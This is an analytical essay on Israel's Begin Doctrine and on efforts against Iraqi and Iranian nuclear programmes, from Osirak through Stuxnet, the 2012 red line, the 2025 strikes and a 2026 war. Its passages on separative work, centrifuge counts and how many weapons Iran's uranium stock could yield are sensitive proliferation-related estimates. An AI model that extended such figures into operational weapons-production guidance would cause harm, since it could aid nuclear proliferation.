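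| The raid did not delay a bomb (Reiter) | France or the IAEA notices cheating, and the fuel stops | French orders to cut off fuel if Iraq misused it |
| The raid created the secret programme (Braut-Hegghammer) | The programme goes on drifting | Budgets and staff lists that jump soon after June 1981 |
| Saddam would have gone secret anyway | Iraq starts hidden plants later in the 1980s | Plans for such plants from before June 1981 |

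Hamza provides some evidence for the first argument. In a 1998 article with Albright, he wrote that the Iraqis believed they could remove uranium from Osirak between inspections and defeat the cameras. But by 2003 he was saying that cheating with that reactor would have been difficult. A surviving plan from the time would be stronger evidence than either statement.

The start date of Project 182 could help test the last argument. Hamza implies that Iraq was already planning the secret reactor in 1981, while Iraqi officials told UN inspectors that the project began in 1985. If documents showed work on it before the raid, Iraq was already moving towards a secret programme, and the raid can at most have sped this up. Reiter thinks that without the raid Iraq would have turned to a secret reactor only some years later, after inspections had frustrated it at Osirak.

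Even this evidence would not separate the effect of the 1981 bombing from that of the threat of further strikes. To do that, historians would need the papers in which Iraqi officials chose sites and approved building designs. If the officials mentioned Israeli aircraft more often than inspectors in those papers, the continuing threat did much to shape the programme.

From the evidence available in 2005, Lewis saw a choice between two dangers, a plutonium reactor under safeguards and a secret enrichment programme, and he preferred the reactor. Israeli ministers could not have known in 1981 that this was the choice, but Begin's opponents in the cabinet had warned that an attack might make Iraq try harder to get nuclear weapons.

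## Threats and sabotage against Iran before June 2025

Iran enriched uranium, the method Iraq had turned to after losing the Osirak reactor, and spread the work over several sites. Israel had destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, each in a single air raid, but one raid could not destroy all of Iran's sites. Until June 2025 Israel relied on sabotage and the threat of an air campaign.

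### A harder target than Iraq or Syria

Iran's main enrichment plant was underground at Natanz. According to the IAEA's report of August 2012, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2012), Iran was feeding uranium gas into groups of centrifuges there that totaled 9,156 machines. A second plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain near Qom and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran made the gas for both plants at Esfahan and built centrifuges in workshops elsewhere. It had also announced ten more enrichment plants without telling the inspectors where they would be.

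Natanz is 860 nautical miles (almost 1,600 kilometres) from the Israeli airfield that American planners used as a reference, roughly one and a half times the distance to Osirak. Israel also had no bomb that could reach the halls at Fordow. According to Sobelman's *Restraining an Ally* (2018), the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, told his Israeli counterpart, Ehud Barak, that Israel could only give Iran "a black eye", while the United States could "deliver the knockout punch".

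Iran could also retaliate. It had missiles that could reach Israel, which Iraq lacked in 1981, and it armed Hezbollah across Israel's northern border. In 2022, the Jerusalem Post put Hezbollah's stock at 130,000 rockets and missiles.

### How much of this layout came from 1981?

The same newspaper's editor wrote that Iran's rulers had scattered and buried their plants because they had learned from the raids on Iraq and Syria. He cited no evidence, and the Syrian raid came too late to explain the underground halls at Natanz. Iran was already building them when an opposition group exposed the site in 2002, five years before that raid.

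The best evidence of why Iran put an enrichment plant at Fordow is a letter it sent the IAEA on 28 October 2009, quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). Iran wrote that Natanz was among the places threatened with military attack, so its atomic energy organisation had asked for a protected site for a "contingency enrichment plant" to continue enrichment after a strike. The letter said the organisation had received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007.

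Iran had reasons to describe Fordow as protection from bombing. It had declared the plant only a month earlier, days before President Barack Obama revealed it publicly, and this was a more respectable purpose than hiding from inspectors. Iran's date for the decision to build was also convenient, because it fell after March 2007, when Iran stopped accepting a rule that it must report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. The IAEA had satellite images of construction at the site in 2002–2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told it that design work had begun in 2006. The agency considered the rule binding throughout, so in its view Iran had broken it whichever date was correct.

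The letter does not mention Osirak or name the country Iran feared. Inter Press Service connects it with American threats after September 2001, when President George W. Bush placed Iran in an "axis of evil". By 2003 American forces were in Iraq and Afghanistan, both neighbours of Iran. Iran also had direct experience of attacks on nuclear sites. Its jets had struck Osirak in 1980, and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr several times later in the Iran-Iraq War. The letter is good evidence that threats of attack made Iran bury its plants, but weak evidence that Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak was the reason, though the raid may have been one of several.

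### Sabotage in place of bombing

Sabotage offered Israel a way to delay Iran's nuclear program without starting a war. Israel has rarely admitted to it, and some of the attributions below are based on press reports and Iranian accusations.

| Date | Action | Apparent purpose | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2009–2010 | Stuxnet malware at Natanz | Break centrifuges unnoticed | From very little to two years |
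| January 2010 – January 2012 | Killing of four scientists | Remove experts and frighten others | No reliable estimate |
| January 2018 | Theft of Iran's nuclear archive | Prove past weapons work | None intended |
| July 2020 | Explosion at a Natanz centrifuge workshop | Stop production of newer centrifuges | One to two years |
| November 2020 | Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the earlier weapons project | Remove its most experienced manager | No reliable estimate |
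| April 2021 | Explosion in the power supply at Natanz | Halt enrichment | About nine months |

Stuxnet was a joint American and Israeli operation, though neither government has officially confirmed it. The malware changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges until some of them broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Sobelman writes that Washington took part partly because it worried that Israel would otherwise bomb Iran.

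Iran recovered quickly from Stuxnet. IAEA figures show that Natanz made about 80 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas a month in 2008–2009 and more than 200 a month in 2011–2012. In early 2013 the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* put output at triple the rate before Stuxnet. The attack may have had some effect, since Iran might have reached that rate sooner without it, but the figures show that any gain had ended within about two years.

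The effect of the killings is harder to measure. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman writes that Mossad drew up a list of fifteen key scientists and killed six. One intended victim, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb in November 2010 and was running Iran's atomic energy organisation within months. By then hundreds of Iranians could build and operate centrifuges, so losing a few specialists mattered less to enrichment than it might have to warhead design.

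Mossad agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took tens of thousands of pages from an archive on a weapons project that Iran had mostly shut down in 2003. Netanyahu presented them on television on 30 April 2018, eight days before President Donald Trump left the nuclear agreement. The papers helped inspectors find places where Iran had used nuclear material without declaring it, but they did not show that Iran was building a bomb in 2018.

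The later explosions also gave Iran reasons to dig deeper and enrich further. In September 2020 its nuclear chief said that a new hall in the mountains near Natanz would replace the workshop destroyed that July. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran* page lists a report that tunnelling was still under way there in March 2024. Two days after the April 2021 explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%. It presented the step as an answer to the attack, though it may have wanted to take it anyway to gain leverage in talks with Washington.

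### The war scare as leverage

Israel had practised for an air campaign for years. In June 2008 more than a hundred of its aircraft flew 862 nautical miles towards Greece and back, two miles more than the distance to Natanz. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, saw the exercise as a signal. He had just advised President Bush to refuse Israel's requests for weapons it could use in such an attack, because granting them would give a foreign government control over a decision that could drag the United States into war.

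The pressure was greatest from late 2011. That November Barak warned that Iran's programme would enter a "zone of immunity" within about nine months, after which it would be too well protected for Israel to destroy. Like the start-up of a reactor, this set a deadline for an attack, but only for Israel, because the United States had heavier bombs and could wait much longer. Once the deadline passed, Israel would depend on an American president's willingness to act, and Barak told Obama that no leader could promise what he would do in a year or two.

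Netanyahu and Barak wanted two things from Washington: sanctions on Iran's oil and central bank, and a military threat that Iran would believe. Sobelman interviewed officials on both sides about how they pursued them:

- In 2011 Netanyahu ordered the army and Mossad to be ready to attack within 15 days.
- American intelligence reportedly detected Israeli aircraft entering and leaving Iranian airspace, apparently to test its defences.
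- In January 2012 Barak called off a joint exercise with American forces. When Panetta asked for two weeks' warning of an attack, Barak refused to promise even 24 hours.
- Israeli ministers had to sign a special secrecy undertaking, and Netanyahu and Barak kept their intentions from most of them.

American officials spied on Israeli bases, watched for moonless nights and sent a second aircraft carrier to the region. They also arranged for a senior official to visit Israel every few weeks, because they thought Israel was unlikely to start a war while the vice president, for example, was on his way. Gary Samore, an adviser to Obama, recalled that stopping an Israeli attack became, in some ways, more urgent than stopping Iran.

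Israel's security chiefs opposed striking Iran alone. Meir Dagan, who had run Mossad during the 2007 raid on Syria, publicly criticized the idea soon after he retired in 2011. By July 2012 an Israeli newspaper, citing American sources, was reporting that the heads of the army and the intelligence services all opposed a strike. The Obama administration encouraged this dissent. According to Majalla's *Obama and the Persian Dilemma*, Washington bypassed the Israeli leadership by strengthening its ties with the security establishment.

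The threat of an Israeli attack changed American policy on sanctions. In December 2011 the Senate voted unanimously for measures against Iran's central bank and oil trade, which the Obama administration had held back for fear of raising oil prices. The European Union followed with an oil embargo, and in March 2012 Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT, the network that banks use for international payments. Iran's crude exports fell by 60%. William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, thought Obama would have imposed such sanctions eventually, but that it might have taken another year without the Israeli threat. American diplomats also used the threat, telling China, Russia, India and others that the alternative to buying less Iranian oil might be an Israeli attack.

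Burns said Israel's preparations for an attack also made the Obama administration keener to negotiate, because a military conflict seemed to be getting closer. Israel had not wanted this. American and Iranian officials opened a secret channel in Oman, which led to an interim deal in November 2013 and a full agreement in July 2015. Dagan also said that Netanyahu had driven Washington to look for a settlement by signalling an attack. Netanyahu called the outcome a "historic mistake".

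### Was it a bluff?

Many people at the time suspected that Israel never meant to attack and was only trying to frighten Washington. Some evidence supports this. Barak said in 2012 that he and Netanyahu had never announced what they wanted, and an Israeli military analyst later reported that some of the alerts were meant to push the Americans into preparing their own attack. Tamir Pardo, who succeeded Dagan at Mossad, was also unsure, and said that if it was a deception, at most two people knew.

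Other evidence points to a real intention to attack. Pardo also thought that a prime minister could not order a countdown just as a drill. In recordings broadcast in 2015, Barak said that he and Netanyahu had wanted to attack in three successive years. He said that in 2010 the chief of staff would not confirm that the army was ready, in 2011 two ministers changed their minds, and in 2012 a joint exercise with American troops interfered. Barak also told Sobelman that in the summer of 2012 a confidant of Netanyahu had raised the idea of striking two weeks before the American election, when Obama would find it hard to object. Barak has an interest in appearing resolute, and nobody else has confirmed every part of his account.

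Most likely, the two leaders had prepared a real military option but had not decided whether to use it. That was enough to worry Washington, because American intelligence could not find out what the leaders themselves had not yet decided. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, thought that many officials would have seen an Israeli raid as an attempt to draw the United States into war, whatever damage it did to Iran. On that view, Israel's limited ability to destroy Fordow did not weaken the threat's effect on Washington.

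Fears of an Israeli strike faded in September 2012. Barak privately told Rahm Emanuel, a confidant of Obama, that he no longer favoured a strike. *Why Netanyahu Backed Down* (Allison and Feldman, 2012) attributes much of this change to American assurances and to close contacts between American and Israeli security officials.

### The red line of September 2012

On 27 September 2012 Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it. The Obama administration had already refused his request to set a red line because it wanted to keep its freedom to decide. According to the Assembly's summary of the speech, he said that "red lines prevent war". The Forward's *Netanyahu Calls for Clear Red Line on Iran* quotes him predicting that, "faced with a clear red line, Iran will back down". He put the line on enrichment because enrichment plants were the only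 installations that outsiders could "definitely see and credibly target".

Netanyahu's drawing marked stages of progress towards a bomb at 70% and 90%, but gave no quantity of uranium. The red line ran just below the final stage, where Iran would be 90% of the way to having enough weapons-grade material, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Netanyahu*. Experts took the line to mark the point where Iran had enough uranium enriched to 20% to make one bomb after further enrichment. When an Israeli television interviewer asked Netanyahu whether this meant 240 kilograms, he did not contest the figure, according to The Algemeiner's *Netanyahu Provides More Insight into His Red Line for Iran*. Others put the amount at 250 kilograms.

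These weights refer to uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges, which is about two-thirds uranium by weight. So 250 kilograms of gas held about 169 kilograms of uranium, of which 20%, or 34 kilograms, was uranium-235. The IAEA's benchmark for one weapon was about 25 kilograms of uranium at 90%, which contains 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235. The line therefore allowed for about a third of the uranium-235 to be lost or left behind in the final enrichment.

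Iran had by then begun turning some of its uranium gas enriched to 20% into a solid oxide, from which it made fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Centrifuges cannot enrich the oxide. The table gives amounts in kilograms of gas and draws on the IAEA report of August 2012, the agency's November report in a second *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2012), the Arms Control Association's *A First Look at the February 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (2013) and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013). A few entries were calculated by subtraction.

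| Date of IAEA report | Total produced at 20% | Sent for conversion or diluted | Left as gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 | 98 | 91 |
| November 2012 | 233 | 98 | 135 |
| February 2013 | 280 | 113 | 167 |
| May 2013 | 324 | 142 | 182 |
| August 2013 | 373 | 187 | 186 |

Netanyahu had said Iran would reach the line by the following spring or summer, and his arithmetic was sound. Iran was making about 15 kilograms a month. If it had converted nothing more after August 2012, its stock would have passed 240 kilograms in June 2013 and reached about 275 by late August. The stock stayed at 186 kilograms only because Iran kept converting material.

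### Deterrence or Iran's own plan?

Iran may well have been following its own plan. It began converting its 20% enriched uranium gas to oxide on 17 December 2011, nine months before Netanyahu's red-line speech, and had sent about half the gas for conversion by the time he spoke. Iran said the oxide was for reactor fuel, and it did put some of that fuel into the Tehran reactor. Iran also did not appear to back down immediately after the speech. It converted no more gas between the August and November reports, and its stock rose by almost half. Inspectors thought the pause had technical causes, according to a newspaper story archived by News Sniffer.

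Iran's later conversion of uranium into oxide is better evidence of deterrence. Iran produced between 43 and 49 kilograms from one report to the next, while the amount it converted rose from nothing to about 15 kilograms, then 29, then 45, until it almost equalled production. A new plant gradually reaching full speed could produce the same pattern. But fuel needs do not explain it well, because by August 2012 Iran had made 31 kilograms of uranium into oxide and put less than 5 of them into finished fuel.

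Iran also seemed to be limiting its production of 20% uranium at Fordow. By November 2012 it had installed all sixteen groups of centrifuges there but was running only four, as it still was the following August. If it had wanted as much 20% uranium as possible, it would have run the rest. Officials and analysts quoted in The Forward's *Obama Won’t Trip Over Netanyahu’s Iran ‘Red Line’* believed that Iran was adjusting its stock to stay below the red line, and Israeli officials privately admitted that the date for reaching it had slipped, perhaps indefinitely. Barak had similarly said he thought the earlier conversion had delayed an Israeli decision by eight to ten months.

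Iran probably held the stock down on purpose. It is less certain that Netanyahu's red line was the reason, because Iran also wanted to escape sanctions and, from 2013, to protect its talks with Washington. An American attack was also a greater danger to Iran than an Israeli one. Brookings' *What Is Iran’s Nuclear Red Line* notes that some observers had interpreted the conversion as a sign of sensitivity to Western concerns in general. Iranian records showing who set the conversion targets, and why, would help settle the question, but none are public.

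At best, the red line limited only Iran's stock of 20% enriched uranium. Between August 2012 and August 2013, the number of centrifuges installed at the main Natanz plant rose from about 9,400 to more than 16,400, including a thousand of a newer, faster type. The faster Iran could enrich, the less 20% material it needed in advance. Israeli officials quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Israeli Officials Warn of Rapid Uranium Enrichment by Iran* soon called the line obsolete.

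Observers also disagreed about whether Iran had already crossed the line. In April 2013, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), a former Israeli intelligence official claimed that Iran could turn the oxide back into gas within days. Others replied that this would be difficult, especially once the oxide was in finished fuel. If the converted material counted, Iran had passed 250 kilograms around the end of 2012. Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA official, told the Washington Institute that Iran might have as much as 280 kilograms even without the converted material. The IAEA's figures do not support his claim, because 280 kilograms was the total Iran had produced by February 2013, and 167 kilograms of that remained as gas.

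The interim deal of November 2013 dealt with the danger shown in Netanyahu's cartoon at the UN. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and agreed to dilute or convert all its 20% enriched gas within six months. The Belfer Center's *Did Obama Best Bibi's Red Line* (2013) argued that Netanyahu should have welcomed this by his own measure. He objected that Iran would keep its centrifuges, which was a reasonable worry but not what he had demanded at the UN.

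### How the line wore away

Under the 2015 agreement, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas and do no enrichment at Fordow for fifteen years. In return, the United States and Europe lifted their main nuclear sanctions. In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored the American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then began to exceed them in steps.

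The US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal failed to assure Iran that compliance would protect it, because the United States punished Iran, with Netanyahu's encouragement, even though it had given up most of its enriched uranium. Supporters of the withdrawal argued that the deal's limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and allied militias. These arguments supported seeking a better agreement, but they gave Iran little reason to expect that a second one would last longer.

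Iran returned to 20% enrichment in January 2021 and reached 60% that April. It also cut back inspections. By September 2023 the IAEA (2023) was reporting that it no longer had daily access to Natanz and Fordow or continuous monitoring of stored centrifuges, among other checks.

Israel then changed its threshold for a strike. In March 2023 an Israeli official said that enriching uranium above 60% could trigger one, according to Axios' *Iran enriching uranium above 60% could trigger strike, Israeli official says* (2023). Inspectors had just found traces of uranium enriched to 84%, but Israel considered the amounts too small to matter. Israel privately gave Western governments this warning. It did not want to name 90% as a public limit because Iran might then feel free to stockpile uranium enriched to just below that level.

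The private line had the same weakness at a lower level. Iran kept enriching uranium to 60%. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024) put its stock at that level at 164.7 kilograms in August 2024, and Iran Watch put it at 408.6 kilograms before the June 2025 attacks. The larger amount contained about 245 kilograms of uranium-235, seven times as much as the 2012 line had allowed, and needed far less further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Iran had passed Netanyahu's original limit, and Israel had not responded with an air campaign.

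The fighting of 2024 weakened some of the reasons for Israel's restraint. In April Israel bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus, Iran replied with more than 300 drones and missiles, and Israel hit a target near Esfahan. In October Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles. Israel and its allies intercepted most of the weapons Iran fired in the two attacks. Later that month Israeli aircraft struck Iran's air defences and missile factories. In the autumn Israel also killed Hezbollah's leader and destroyed much of the group's rocket arsenal, so Iran could no longer count on those rockets to deter an attack.

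The same losses gave Iran more reason to want a bomb, because an Israeli attack was becoming easier while Iran's other means of deterring one were failing. *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2025) noted in April 2025 that Iranians were discussing building nuclear weapons more openly than in early 2024.

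## Open war on Iran's nuclear programme, 2025–2026

Before dawn on 13 June 2025, about 200 Israeli aircraft attacked Iran. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman two days later for a sixth round of talks about Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike the Iraqi and Syrian reactors, Iran's enrichment plants were already running, and they had produced a large stock of uranium close to weapons grade.

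### Was Iran building a bomb?

Netanyahu cited the size of Iran's uranium stock and also said that in recent months Iran had taken new steps to turn the uranium into weapons. The Israeli army said Iran had made progress on bomb parts, and Israeli diplomats named two, a uranium metal core and a neutron source to start the chain reaction.

In June, American intelligence agencies still stood by their March assessment that Iran was not building a weapon. CNN reported that the agencies thought Iran needed up to three years to build a bomb and deliver it to a target. Trump said he did not care what his director of national intelligence had told Congress, and that Iran had been very close to having a weapon. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one.

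These estimates differed partly because they measured different things. In *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*, an INSS study, Zimmt (2026) judges that Iran could have enriched its stock to 90% in less than two weeks and was probably a few months from a first, basic nuclear capability. A warhead small and tough enough for a missile takes much longer, so "a few months" and "three years" can both be right. Neither figure is evidence that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

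Zimmt, who works for an Israeli institute, agrees with the Americans on that point. He thinks Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered a bomb, probably because he feared a war with Israel or, worse, with the United States. If so, the threat of force had kept Iran from building a bomb, though not from taking the many steps before that. The attack undercut that success by showing Iran's leaders that stopping just short of a bomb would not protect them.

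### Twelve days in June

Israel killed the heads of Iran's armed forces and of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, along with more than a dozen nuclear scientists. According to the IAEA, the bombing affected one unfinished reactor and seven declared plants that had held nuclear material.

The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. Its B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound "bunker-buster" bombs, twelve on Fordow and two on Natanz. Israel has neither these bombs nor an aircraft that can carry them. A US submarine also fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan.

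| Site | Purpose | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Two enrichment plants, the larger one underground | Israel, then the United States | Ruined pilot plant, direct hits on the underground halls |
| Fordow | Enrichment to 60% inside a mountain | Mainly the United States | Severe damage, but not complete destruction |
| Isfahan | Making gas for centrifuges, storing enriched uranium in tunnels | Israel, then the United States | Severe damage above ground, most of the stored uranium probably intact |
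| Khondab | Heavy-water reactor, never started | Israel | Damage to a reactor with no fuel in it |

Khondab was the only target of the kind Israel had previously attacked under the Begin Doctrine, a reactor that had not yet started operating. The most important target was the uranium in tunnels under Isfahan, and bombs could do little about it. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told senators that the tunnels were too deep for the bunker-busters.

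Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and attacked an American base in Qatar. The Israeli strikes killed about 1,000 people in Iran. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

### Months or years?

Governments and agencies disagreed at once about how long the attacks had delayed Iran.

| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | 22 June | The enrichment sites were "obliterated" |
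| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early report | 24 June | A delay of a few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | A delay of many years |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | 25 June | Key plants would take years to rebuild |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | Late June | Some centrifuges could be running again within months |
| US Defense Department | 2 July | A delay of one to two years, probably nearer two |

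The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote its report within about two days of the American strikes and expressed low confidence in it, so it deserves less weight than the later estimates. Much of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from what each one covers. Rebuilding an industry the size of Natanz could well take years, while installing a few hundred centrifuges in a new hall might take months. The Israeli commission expected the delay to last only if Iran could not get at its nuclear material, a condition that newspapers often left out.

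Iran did lose enrichment capacity. Its own officials said it had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran's uranium enriched to 60% had probably survived, according to the same article.

### How many weapons could the uranium make?

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The weight is for the uranium alone, without the fluorine in the gas. The number of possible weapons follows in three steps:

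1. At 60%, the stock contains 264.5 kilograms of uranium-235.
2. Centrifuges would split the gas into a richer and a poorer stream. If the poorer stream still contained 20% uranium-235, Iran would end up with 251.9 kilograms at 90% and 189 kilograms of leftovers.
3. At 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium per bomb, 251.9 kilograms is enough for ten.

The IAEA formally uses a slightly different measure, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 itself. By that measure, 264.5 kilograms is also enough for ten weapons, the number given in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. A bomb could take more or less uranium than this, depending on how skilled and careful its designer is.

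Step 2 could be done in a small plant. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, and this step takes about 560 of them for ten weapons, or 56 each. Outside analysts estimate that the IR-6, one of Iran's advanced centrifuges, produces about five units a year. Zimmt thinks Iran still has at least several hundred advanced machines. If Iran could get 300 IR-6s running, it could complete this step for one weapon in about two weeks and for all ten in four or five months. A hall for 300 centrifuges is far easier to hide than Natanz.

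Iran would then have to turn the gas into metal, shape the cores and build the rest of the weapon. The loss of laboratories and scientists would hinder these steps most. Its less enriched uranium matters much less for now. The stock enriched to up to 5% may hold 300 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the 60% stock, but only a large enrichment plant could bring it to weapons grade quickly.

### From single raids to repeated enforcement

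Three days after the June ceasefire, Defence Minister Israel Katz said he had told the army to prepare an "enforcement" plan for Iran. The plan was to keep Israel's control of Iranian airspace and stop Iran from rebuilding its nuclear programme and missile production. Israel was already doing something similar in Lebanon, where it kept bombing Hezbollah after their November 2024 ceasefire whenever it judged the group was rearming.

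Israel has to do much more to enforce the Begin Doctrine this way than it did in 1981. Iraq never rebuilt Osirak, but Iran's engineers can build new centrifuges. Israel therefore has to detect the rebuilding and attack again before Iran finishes, for as long as a hostile government in Tehran wants nuclear weapons capability. This requires good intelligence for years, and each campaign has to delay Iran long enough to justify the losses and expense.

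If the American estimate of one to two years was right, Israel could have waited until at least mid-2026 before attacking again, but the second war began after eight months. Zimmt reports that Iran had by then worked to restore part of its enrichment capability at Fordow and sped up construction at Pickaxe Mountain, the tunnel complex near Natanz. But the timing makes more sense if the nuclear programme was only one of several reasons for the war.

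### The war that began in February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and Grossi attended to advise them on verification. The war started two days after the second round.

- **28 February:** The United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes and killed Khamenei and other leaders. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf.
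- **8 April:** Pakistan arranged a two-week ceasefire. Talks in Islamabad then failed and the US Navy blockaded Iran, but on 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely.
- **17 June:** The American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that lifted both blockades and gave negotiators 60 days to agree on final terms.
- **8 July:** Fighting resumed after Iran attacked merchant ships in the strait. It has continued on and off since, and the United States is blockading Iran again.

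The US Defense Department estimated that it had spent $48.3 billion on the war by November 2026. The fighting had killed thousands of people and caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record. It had also raised the cost of living, which was widely thought to have contributed to the Republicans' heavy defeat in that month's congressional elections.

The declared aims of the war included preventing an Iranian bomb, overthrowing the regime, and punishing it for massacring protesters that winter. Lin-Greenberg (2026) observes in *The ambiguity spiral in Iran* that Trump wavered over the war's purpose almost from the start. The choice of targets is better evidence of that purpose than the speeches are. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) lists Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile and drone launch sites, and military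 airfields among the targets.

From satellite images, the IAEA could confirm strikes on only a few nuclear targets: the entrance buildings at Natanz and a plant at Khondab that makes heavy water for reactors. Iran also reported attacks on the grounds of its Bushehr power station, where the images showed damage about 350 metres from the reactor. The reactor contains radioactive fuel, so a direct hit could have spread fallout, which Israel had timed its earlier raids to avoid.

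The two aims also worked against each other. For years Iranian officials had cited Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons, and Zimmt describes Khamenei as content with threshold status. His son and successor, Mojtaba, may not be committed to that position. When Israel and the United States killed the elder Khamenei, they removed the person who had most clearly kept Iran at the threshold and gave his successors a strong reason to want a weapon that might protect them personally.

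### What inspectors can no longer see

Until June 2025, outsiders knew almost exactly how much 60%-enriched uranium Iran had. A year later, the IAEA reported that it could give no information on the size, composition or location of the stock, or on how many centrifuges Iran possessed. Inspectors should normally check such uranium every month.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July 2025. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, but UN sanctions returned later that month. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for reports on the missing uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. Inspectors visited some plants that the bombing had missed, but since the second war began they have reached only Bushehr, in June and September 2026.

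Two places at Isfahan worry IAEA inspectors most. One is the tunnel complex where Iran stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around its entrance, and Iran refused a request to inspect it. The other is an enrichment plant that Iran declared only on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the Israeli attack began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels.

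Iran says it is keeping inspectors out because of the threat of attack. According to the Associated Press, it told the IAEA that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear sites. It also wanted assurances that its information would stay confidential, after the United States offered rewards of up to $20 million for information on the programme. A government that expects more bombing has reason to fear that inspectors' reports will help an attacker choose targets.

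Fear of bombing cannot fully explain Iran's limits on inspections, though. Iran stopped giving early notice of new plants and allowing short-notice visits to undeclared places in February 2021, more than four years before the first air campaign. The war ended what was left of an inspection system that Iran had weakened. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany called Iran's conduct "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November.

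### The referral to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The board had found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025, and its rules then required it to report Iran to the Council. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the board delayed the report in June and again in September 2025 to give Iran time to change course.

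The referral mainly concerns uranium traces that inspectors found at undeclared sites, which Western officials link to weapons work before 2003, rather than the stock that inspectors lost track of in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called new penalties unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. The UN had also restored its earlier sanctions a year before, so the Council had less to threaten. Iran rejected the resolution's legal basis.

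### Pickaxe Mountain and Behjatabad

After the 2020 explosion at Natanz, Iran announced a hall in a nearby mountain, so earlier sabotage helped to shape the current list of targets. The United States and Israel now suspect that Iran is building a deep underground nuclear site at Pickaxe. Trump has said it would be a key target in any new strikes, according to Ravid (2026), in *Trump to Axios*.

Nobody outside Iran has confirmed what the tunnels will hold. They could house a centrifuge workshop, an enrichment plant or a uranium store, and satellite images of trucks and spoil heaps do not show which. There are also reports of construction at Behjatabad, but its purpose is unclear. With inspectors shut out, Israel may have to choose between bombing a site without knowing its purpose and letting Iran finish it.

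### What does Iran intend?

In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei, said on television that if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister, he would support building a bomb. Zimmt takes the remark as further evidence that Iran is rethinking its nuclear doctrine. Shamkhani was talking about a past decision, so the remark is not evidence of a current weapons project.

Zimmt collects many Iranian statements for and against building nuclear weapons. In September 2025, 71 members of parliament called for them. After the second war another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, argued that Iran should finish a bomb because it had already suffered the consequences of building one. This is a weakness of repeated enforcement, because the threat of an attack deters less once the attack has happened, unless the next one would be considerably worse.

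Other Iranians doubt that a bomb would deter attacks. Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, an adviser to the head of the Revolutionary Guards, listed ten cases of attacks on nuclear-armed states or their forces. Zimmt replies that nuclear weapons may still deter attacks that threaten a regime's survival, which are the kind Iran's rulers fear most. Ariabarzan Mohammadi, a professor in Tehran, thinks deterrence would take at least thirty bombs and ten tests. Iran's uranium enriched to 60% would be enough for only about a third of that number.

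In September 2025, before the war that killed Khamenei, Abdolrasool Divsallar of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research argued that Iran would need enough conventional strength to hold off an attack while it assembled its first bomb, as well as good intelligence about what would provoke Israel. He thought Iran had neither and that its generals knew this, so he expected no change in its doctrine.

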